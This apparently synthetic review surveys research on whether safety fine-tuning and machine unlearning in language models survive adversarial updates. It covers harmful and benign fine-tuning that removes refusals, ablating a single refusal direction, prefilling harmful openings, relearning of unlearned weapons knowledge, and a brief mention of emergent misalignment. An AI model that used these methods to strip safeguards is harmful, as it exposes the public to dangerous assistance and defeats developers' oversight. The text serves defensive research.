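# Whether safety fine-tuning and unlearning survive adversarial updates to a deployed model

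## Safety fine-tuning, unlearning and what it means for them to survive

Developers use safety fine-tuning and machine unlearning to limit what a trained language model will do. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Safety fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests, while unlearning adjusts them so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Anyone who can change the weights again, or get the developer to change them, may be able to reverse either adjustment. Researchers study how much effort that takes, mostly by carrying out attacks themselves and measuring the result.

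### Pretraining, refusal and forgetting

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer trains a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each next token from the ones before. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that knowledge is hard to remove later, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A model that has only been pretrained does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

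Safety fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training that follows pretraining. In its simplest form, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In another common form, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Both forms change how the model responds to a request, but neither is designed to remove information it has already learned.

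Unlearning aims to delete something from a model, and its strictest definition compares the result with a model that never saw the material. The developer could produce such a model by discarding the data to be forgotten and training a new model on the rest. Because training involves chance, repeated runs would produce slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as requiring the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as the weights of these retrained models. Matching answers on a finite list of questions does not meet that standard.

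Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so most practical methods approximate. They search for weights that keep this sum low:

J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

Here L_f is high while the model still shows knowledge of the material to forget, L_r is high when it does badly on everything else, and Ω grows as the weights move away from their old values. The three multipliers set how much each term counts. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, L_f is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.

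### A person's data and a dangerous ability

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), researchers first proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright, and only later applied it to removing hazardous abilities, such as helping with explosives, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The two uses share many techniques but involve different tasks.

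In the privacy case, the target is a set of records. European data protection law gives individuals a right to have their data erased, and regulators have shown interest in how language models handle personal data. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later set the decision aside. Because the records are known, the unlearned model can be compared, at least in principle, with a model retrained without them.

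A dangerous ability can't be traced to a definite list of training documents. It may draw on thousands of them, many harmless on their own, and Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient set of texts to forget can leave out some that contributed. Researchers therefore fall back on exams and test prompts. A low score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model has stopped expressing it, which Xu and colleagues call behavioural suppression. The difference hardly matters to an ordinary user, but it matters a great deal once someone can train the model further.

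### Three openings for an adversary

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can obtain, run and change, are the most exposed to adversarial updates. Their developers lose several controls on release. Users can trivially switch off filters that sit outside the model and screen its inputs and outputs, as Casper and colleagues explain, and nobody can monitor use centrally. The developer can no longer enforce rules about who may have access, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. The developer also cannot recall a bad release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The developer does control everything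 before release: the pretraining data, the safety training and any attempt to harden the weights against tampering. Tampering here means later changes to the weights or internal activations that weaken the safeguards.

A fine-tuning service gives the provider much more control. The customer uploads data, the provider trains its model on them, and the weights never leave the provider's servers. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a setting in which the customer chooses only the data. The provider can filter or alter the upload, choose the training algorithm and its settings, and control how the finished model is deployed. Huang and colleagues describe an upload by the share p of harmful examples in it. At p = 0 the fine-tuning is benign but may still weaken safeguards, and they consider careless customers more common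 than malicious ones. They require a defence to keep harmfulness low after training on the customer's data (resistance) without reducing performance on the customer's legitimate task (stability). Resistance alone is not enough, because a provider could achieve it by rejecting every upload.

The third opening is the deletion request, a data owner's demand that a model forget that person's data. One party submits the request, another approves it and an operator carries it out, though a single company may both approve it and carry it out. The operator controls the weights, the remaining data and the choice of unlearning method, and can check whether a claim is genuine. The requester decides what the model should forget and when, which gives them a narrow influence over an update to the weights. A privacy law may oblige the operator to act on the request.

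### Survival as a testable claim

Casper and colleagues observe that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A claim that a safeguard survives is therefore testable only if it specifies a class of attacks, a budget for the attacker and a threshold for harm.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if a measure of safety stays high across a broad range of strong attacks by an adversary with limited computing power. Xu and colleagues add that researchers should fix their thresholds before judging success, and that every tested attack must stay within them. Put together, and with a condition on the attacked model's usefulness, these ideas give the following statement. A safeguard on a model θ survives the attack class A at budget B if

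H(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every attack a in A with cost(a) ≤ B and U(a(θ)) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(θ).

The released weights are θ, and the weights after the attack are a(θ). H measures harm, and τ is the maximum tolerable harm. U measures general capability, such as the score on a broad exam, and δ is the largest share of that capability an attack can destroy and still count.

The class A differs between the three openings. An attacker with downloaded weights can make any change, one using a fine-tuning service can only choose the dataset, and one using deletion requests can only submit a sequence of them. A safeguard may therefore survive in one setting and fail in another. The budget B has a natural ceiling. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that nobody will spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost on an attack, because the attacker could train an unprotected model for that money. They give 500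 training steps as an example of a reasonable limit.

The condition on U excludes attacks that make a model look dangerous but wreck its capabilities. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the attack settings that gave the highest harm score in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark for tampering attacks. With no limit on lost capability, the settings they found lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the general exam MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but is unlikely to help anyone carry them out. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that lowered the exam score by at most a tenth of its original value. With a looser limit of 20%, they found higher harm scores on some models, so the choice of δ affects the verdict.

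The condition suits tests of weapons knowledge better than tests of privacy. A model that prints someone's home address has leaked it even if the model's general knowledge is damaged, so it makes sense for a privacy test to count that harm regardless of the model's exam score.

The defender's model must also be useful, so U(θ) has to be high before the attack begins. Without this requirement, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could make any model perfectly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise.

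### What happens in a training step

Most attacks in this literature consist of more training, and studies usually count their budget in steps. In one step the program takes a small batch of examples, computes how badly the model predicts them (the loss), and works out in which direction each weight should move to lower that loss. It then moves the weights:

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

where g, the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. With a very small η the model barely changes. With a very large one it breaks down and produces nonsense. Between those extremes, the choice can decide whether an attack succeeds, so a fair test tries several rates.

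An attacker who uses full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. At rank r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Because LoRA trains so few numbers, people with modest hardware can fine-tune models, for hostile purposes or otherwise.

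### The three measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully after an attack. It depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and on who or what judges the responses. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attacker may try K times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. The Judge can change the rate so much that a figure reported without naming the judge is nearly useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges on responses to one kind of attack. A program that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, while a language model that graded content counted 2.7%. Many of the responses only repeated the request in translation.

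The StrongREJECT score is a partial answer to that problem. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote and collected 313 prompts that the major providers' models refuse, and had a language model grade each answer on three points: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with "refused" equal to 1 or 0 and the other two grades, given from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and earns a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does empty babble. Against 1,361 responses that people had graded, a search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on this scale and the StrongREJECT rubric by 0.01. Studies usually report an average over prompts, and an average of 0.5 could mean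 full answers to half of them or mediocre answers to all.

WMDP-Bio tests knowledge, whereas the first two measures concern willingness (StrongREJECT also measures some ability). It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The questions test biothreat knowledge only indirectly. A high score shows expert-level background knowledge, which is some way short of the ability to make a weapon.

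### Reading "from 25% to 60% in 30 steps"

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta's open-weight Llama family that had been treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's internal representation of a topic. The model scored 25.9% on the WMDP-Bio exam. They then fine-tuned all its weights on other questions from the same exam, and after 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 it scored 63.4%.

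The starting figure is no better than guessing. Random guessing on the 255-question test set would often score anywhere from 20% to 30%, so small differences near the bottom are not meaningful. The budget was only 180 questions, used six at a time over 30 steps. The runs stopped soon after passing 60%, so the final figure is not an upper limit.

At a learning rate ten times smaller, the same model reached only 55.8% after 510 steps. A researcher who had tried only that rate, with a threshold of 60%, could have reported that the safeguard survived 510 steps of attack. The report would have been accurate for that attack but badly misleading about how well the model resists attacks in general.

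The ordinary Llama model, which had not undergone unlearning, began at 48.2% and also passed 60%, after between 10 and 93 steps depending on the learning rate. It needed 20 steps at the learning rate where the RMU model needed 30. Training on exam questions evidently raised scores beyond what the model could show before, perhaps by teaching the format of the exam along with its content. The RMU model's jump from 25.9% to 63.4% is thus a mixture of recovered knowledge and new learning. The speed of the jump suggests that much of the old knowledge was still there, though this experiment alone is not enough to determine how much.

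Comparing figures from different studies requires the same care. For an unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% on the biology questions, while Rosati and colleagues measured 51% on a smaller set. Step counts are not directly comparable either, because the amount of text per step varies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is an average of 30,000 tokens a step, far more text than six exam questions.

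### Proof and test

The formula for survival covers every attack in a class, and no laboratory can try them all. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks against their defence, adding new ones when these broke early versions, which is thorough by the standards of the field. Even so, failed attacks only make a claim of survival more plausible, while a single successful attack refutes it. Results also depend on who runs the attacks. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, whereas Casper and colleagues put the best figure confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps.

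A proof would cover attacks that nobody has thought of, provided its assumptions hold. Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the resulting model is statistically close to one retrained without the data. This guarantee covers the influence of particular records and does not by itself bound what an attacker can teach the model afterwards. Rosati and colleagues found no earlier method for resisting further training that had any theoretical guarantee. They prove that their own method slows training, but only against someone who is not trying to get around it.

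### Where researchers differ

Researchers disagree largely about where a lasting safeguard would have to be built. Some think refusal training changes a model only superficially, so that a little further training undoes it, and some think unlearning likewise hides knowledge without removing it. Tamirisa and colleagues believe that developers can train resistance into the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues would keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. Others hope to remove it afterwards, by training a fresh network to imitate the old one's safe behaviour (distillation), by confining the knowledge to weights they can then delete (localization), or by suppressing it more deeply. Some think the provider of a hosted model should guard the update itself, and some think personal data requires proof that the model has forgotten it. Researchers also dispute whether trained-in defences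 hold when outsiders attack them, whether there is a limit in principle to what any defence can achieve, and whether it is enough to make an attack require more resources.

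## The view that refusal training is a thin layer

On this view, safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves its ability to answer them intact. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, before it learns to refuse, and it can refuse a request without forgetting anything. A small change that makes the model refuse harmful requests is enough to satisfy the training objective, so a second small change may be enough to make it answer them again.

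If refusal training is a thin layer, refusals should disappear after very little training, most general abilities should survive, and restoring refusals should be about as easy as removing them. Experiments since 2023 support much of this when the training data are harmful, but results with harmless data vary widely.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, going through the set five times. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5.

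The rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmful requests rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. With 100 examples it reached 91.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five training steps on ten examples, and to about 80% with 50 or 100 examples. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, and Qi and colleagues took the imbalance between that number and the few needed for their attack as a sign that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes".

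Harmless data had a weaker effect. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. A similar collection, Dolly, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2 started below 1% on both and ended at 16.1% and 12.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases. In every run on harmless data, the models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

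These figures come from old models and a service as it stood in 2023. The researchers reported their results to OpenAI before publication, and the company may have changed its safeguards since. The finding about harmless data has had a more lasting influence because it affects ordinary customers as well as attackers.

### Harmless data on newer models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses in recent work. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, using both full-parameter training and LoRA, and measured attack success on the same kind of harmful requests as the 2023 work. They also tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%.

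| Training on harmless data | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, full-parameter | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, full-parameter | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

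The Llama result with 100 examples is large, but the model also lost a fifth of its exam score, twice the loss that Hossain and colleagues allowed when they counted attacks in TamperBench. Two other results are clearer because the models lost much less. Qwen's attack success rose to 63.6% while its exam score fell by only 6%, and Llama's reached 44.8% with LoRA and 5,000 examples while its score fell by about 5%. With 5,000 examples and full-parameter fine-tuning, Llama scored close to guessing, which left it of little use.

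More refusal training of the usual kind did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a further 10,000 examples of refusals, which lowered its attack success rate to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. The researchers also tested the idea that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset cause most of the loss of safety, because they push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. Training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety still produced an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

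*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller changes after training three small Llama and Qwen models on ordinary Alpaca data. Average harmfulness on one standard set of prompts stayed between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, the model that lost most of its refusals in the table. The training method probably explains much of the difference, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA, and the Llama model in the table also kept its refusals after a short LoRA run.

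LoRA is not a dependable protection, though. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such losses, reports one-pass LoRA training of four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less often than before. Training on mathematics problems lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data lowered one model's rate by 0.3 points and another's by 64.5. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but a gap of 64 points between two models trained on the same subject is hard to attribute to chance.

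Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers paired such requests with ordinary helpful answers, so that training pushed against the model's refusals without containing anything harmful. Harmfulness scores on the same prompts rose to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with about 4.6 or 4.7 after training on openly harmful data. They rose substantially only when the model could not meet the training objective by learning a narrow exception. On this account, safety weakens when training leads the model to stop refusing, and harmful content is only one way to do that. This does not explain why full-parameter training on ordinary Alpaca requests, which rarely trigger refusals, removed most of Llama's refusals.

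Language is another source of variation. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and trained six small models on the nine versions, producing 357 models for comparison, including repeats and variants. Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests after training. The smallest Qwen model mostly complied with fewer, perhaps because its general quality had dropped. Gemma-3-4B barely changed in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language, which a developer testing only in English would have missed.

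Some apparent losses of safety are measurement errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models with LoRA for five passes on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell, and the two 8B models ended near where they had started. One smaller model's harmfulness rate appeared to jump from 27% to 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but models trained on that task often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked either safer or less safe than the original, depending on which of two sets of harmful requests was used to test it.

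Researchers also disagree about how much of the safety loss from fine-tuning is avoidable. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss often comes from poor training settings, not from an inherent conflict between safety and usefulness. In a *DataRx* (2026) test, however, Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models compared, lost refusals even at a low learning rate. Higher rates usually gave better results on the customer's task, so customers have a reason to choose the riskier setting.

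Models already adapted for medicine show similarly mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares two Qwen3 models with medically trained versions of them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger, so size gave no protection in this test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall gain in safety from the medical training. One family of medical models became consistently safer, while several others became less safe.

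Much of this disagreement comes from how people run the experiments. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing costs usually limit a study to one run at one setting, and that earlier studies conflict even on whether more passes through the data reduce safety further. Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove refusals from current open-weight models, but nobody can yet predict reliably from the dataset alone whether it will, so a developer has to test each tuned model.

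### The first words of an answer

Three explanations compete for why refusals come off so easily. The best developed concerns the opening of the answer. Because a model writes its answer token by token, the probability of a harmful answer splits into two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of beginning a harmful answer and a 0.8 probability of continuing it to the end, which makes the whole answer 40% likely. Safety training can cut that to 0.08% by lowering the first probability to 0.001 and leaving the second at 0.8. The model then looks safe, but it is just as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

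Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models follow this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. The version of the model without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but forcing it to begin with a refusal phrase lowered that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Giving the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer to continue raised its attack success rate to 42.1%. The two versions' predictions for each token of a harmful answer differed most in the first few tokens.

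Fine-tuning also changes the model most at the start of its response. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most for the first tokens, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They then repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest, and attack success reached only 4.6%. This is good evidence that changes to the first tokens help cause the attack to succeed. However, the penalty is useful only to whoever controls the training, and an attacker with downloaded weights would leave it out.

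Safety training concentrates on a few tokens at the start of a reply partly because people tend to put refusals there, so the training examples do too. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that common training methods penalise large departures from the original model, and that changing the first few tokens can change the whole answer with only a small departure.

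The account describes where the behaviour changes but explains little about what changes inside the network. Safety also depends on more than the opening words of an answer. Guo and colleagues put an apology at the start of the answers of two Llama models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmless data. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for one model but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the other, which still gave a harmful answer after the apology in about a third of cases.

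### One direction in the activations

A second explanation is based on activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer while processing text. The difference between the average activations for many harmful requests and for many harmless ones is a direction in the space of possible activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such direction in each chat model they examined. Removing it from the activations made the models stop refusing most of a standard set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Because refusal depends on one direction among thousands, anyone with the weights can easily disable it without further training.

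A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), argues against the single-direction account using different categories of request that a model should refuse. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, also depart from that account. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), changing such a model's activations is less effective at switching off refusals when its written reasoning stays fixed, because the reasoning also pushes it towards refusal. A chain of thought that leans towards compliance can also weaken refusals with no change to the activations. The original finding still describes an effective way to switch off refusals in ordinary chat models, but it may not describe everything that produces them.

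It also leaves open why ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect, since fine-tuning does not seem to delete the direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that during harmless training, a model's weights drift steadily towards directions associated with harmful behaviour, while their position along the safety directions does not change. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in activations. In their tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger.

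### The wrapper account

In 2023 Jain and colleagues proposed a more general theory that covers all fine-tuning. They trained small networks on artificial tasks, where they could check directly which abilities a network had, and then fine-tuned the networks so that an ability seemed to vanish. The ability was usually still there. Fine-tuning had added a minimal change, which they called a wrapper, that controlled whether the network used the ability. A little more training brought the ability back.

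In a follow-up, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to safety. They built artificial requests that combine a task, such as designing something, with a safe or dangerous object. They examined three safety fine-tuning methods, one of them a form of unlearning, and found that each made only minimal changes to the weights of the layers they studied.

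Results from larger models provide some support for this view. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten refusal examples were enough to bring Guo and colleagues' models back to 0% attack success, and ten seem too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that the shape of the loss on harmful content stays much the same after fine-tuning, and concludes that safety behaviour is still present but has shifted to less influential parts of the weights. Guo and colleagues also restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing by copying the activations after the last layer from the safe model into the tuned one. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because those activations almost completely determine the next token.

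The wrapper account explains why the attacks are fast and repair is easy, but not where in a large model the wrapper is, or why harmless data disturb it in one model and hardly affect it in another. Most of the evidence also concerns whether models refuse, rather than whether they retain dangerous knowledge. When Wang and colleagues trained a model entirely on their altered harmless examples, 94% of its answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, yet their average harmfulness was only 2.47 out of 5. A model that no longer refuses may still give vague or poor answers, so researchers have to test dangerous knowledge directly to show that it is intact.

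### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues discovered a related effect, now called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave on unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humanity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises that work and describes a newer experiment, in which researchers trained two models on medical advice and varied the subtly harmful share from none to all. Harmful advice made the models favour self-interested behaviour and comply more with harmful requests, a far larger shift than correct advice produced.

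Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them and may behave normally with everyone else, whereas an emergently misaligned model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question. The training data also differ, since insecure code and bad medical advice are faulty, while Alpaca and Dolly consist of ordinary help. The medical experiment shows that the two effects can occur together, so a rise in harmful answers is not enough to tell which has happened.

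Emergent misalignment only partly fits the thin-layer view. It confirms that a narrow round of training can overturn behaviour that developers worked hard to instil. But removing a barrier to answering would not explain changes in the model's general conduct, such as volunteering hostile opinions.

### Training refusals that begin later

If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, developers could extend it to later ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on 256 examples in which a refusal could begin up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer, mixed with harmless instructions to keep the model useful. This training reduced the success rate of attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also resisted two other kinds of attack better, and its score on a test of general helpfulness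 fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Two later papers show that safety need not depend on the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that models seem to keep an internal judgement of whether an answer is harmful while they write it, and that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn can activate this judgement midway. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of the training over the whole assessment rather than just the first few tokens. But overwriting the decision still changes how safe the reply is, so an attacker who can retrain the model has an obvious target.

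Deeper refusals helped less against further training. The Llama-2 model with later refusals lost less of its safety than the original when Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned both on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safety, although attacks succeeded less often than on the original in several cases. The formula for the opening and the rest of an answer suggests why. Refusals that can begin late lower the second factor as well as the first, which stops an attacker who can only supply an opening, but an attacker who trains the model on complete harmful answers raises both.

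## The view that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it

Unlearning, unlike refusal training, is meant to remove knowledge from a model. Some researchers think the usual methods only stop the model from expressing that knowledge and leave most of it in the weights. If they are right, a little further training should bring the knowledge back, much faster than a model that never had it could learn it. The knowledge might even return when the training data do not contain it.

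### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The main unlearning methods differ mostly in L_f, the forgetting term in the sum J given earlier. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to a text, and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training loss, minimises

L_f = average of log p over the texts to forget.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the texts to keep:

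J = (average of log p over texts to forget) − α · (average of log p over texts to keep)

where α sets the weight of the second part.

The first term gives training no stopping point, because log p can fall without limit and the gradient does not shrink as a text becomes less likely. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied gradient ascent and gradient difference to Llama-3.1-8B to make it forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Its accuracy on a general exam fell from 65.7% to 26.8% with gradient ascent and to 24.0% with gradient difference, both close to what guessing would give.

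Making the forgotten answers very improbable is also the wrong target. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One question asks which of an author's books best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. A model retrained without that author made up a plausible title, while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The original model gave the made-up title a higher probability than the gibberish, so an objective that rewards unlikely text scores the gibberish higher. The retrained model's probabilities for the forgotten answers also varied widely, because the remaining data make some answers easier to predict than others.

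### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the first term with one that cannot fall below zero:

L_f = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β controls how soon the push weakens. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by a weight

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), with r = p/p₀.

At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the text becomes less likely, w shrinks. With the common setting β = 0.1 and an answer of 50 tokens, if each token becomes about 37% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls to a ten-billionth of its old value and w falls to 0.18.

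NPO usually does less damage for this reason. In Ataee and Triantafillou's comparison, it left general accuracy at 62.9%. But like gradient ascent, it acts on the probability of particular texts, so a change that merely blocks the model from producing those texts would satisfy either objective.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the network. Let h be the activation at one chosen layer, h₀ its value before unlearning, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets the size of the target. RMU minimises

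J = (average of ‖h − c·u‖² over texts to forget) + α · (average of ‖h − h₀‖² over texts to keep).

The first part moves the activation towards a meaningless vector when the text is about the unwanted subject, so the later layers receive something close to noise. The second part keeps the activation where it was for other text. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods of this kind at layer 7 and trains only some of the weights in layers 5 to 7. Every later layer keeps its old weights and any knowledge they hold.

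Dang and colleagues also tried a variant with the target h₀ + c·v, where h₀ is the original activation and v is a direction they chose. An activation that met this target exactly would keep all its original information, shifted by a constant. Yet with a random v, the score of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 55.7% to 25.5%, no better than guessing. With a v that represents truthfulness, the score fell to 25.0% and the model did better on a separate test of truthful answers. A model that scores no better than guessing may therefore still hold the information. Dang and colleagues accept that their variant may not erase the knowledge and that further training can bring it back.

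### The relearning test and its yardstick

A relearning test trains the unlearned model further and measures how much of the forgotten material returns. Further training can also teach a model something new, or simply show it what an answer usually looks like, so the result needs a yardstick. The proper one is a model retrained without the data and then given the same further training. If A_u(t) and A_r(t) are the scores of the unlearned and retrained models after t steps, the gap

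A_u(t) − A_r(t)

is the part of the recovery that comes from what unlearning left behind.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a model retrained without some of TOFU's authors still scored 0.414 on questions about them. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference. The model could score this high without having seen those authors because answers in TOFU share much of their phrasing. An unlearned model whose score climbs back to 0.4 may therefore have recovered no knowledge of the authors.

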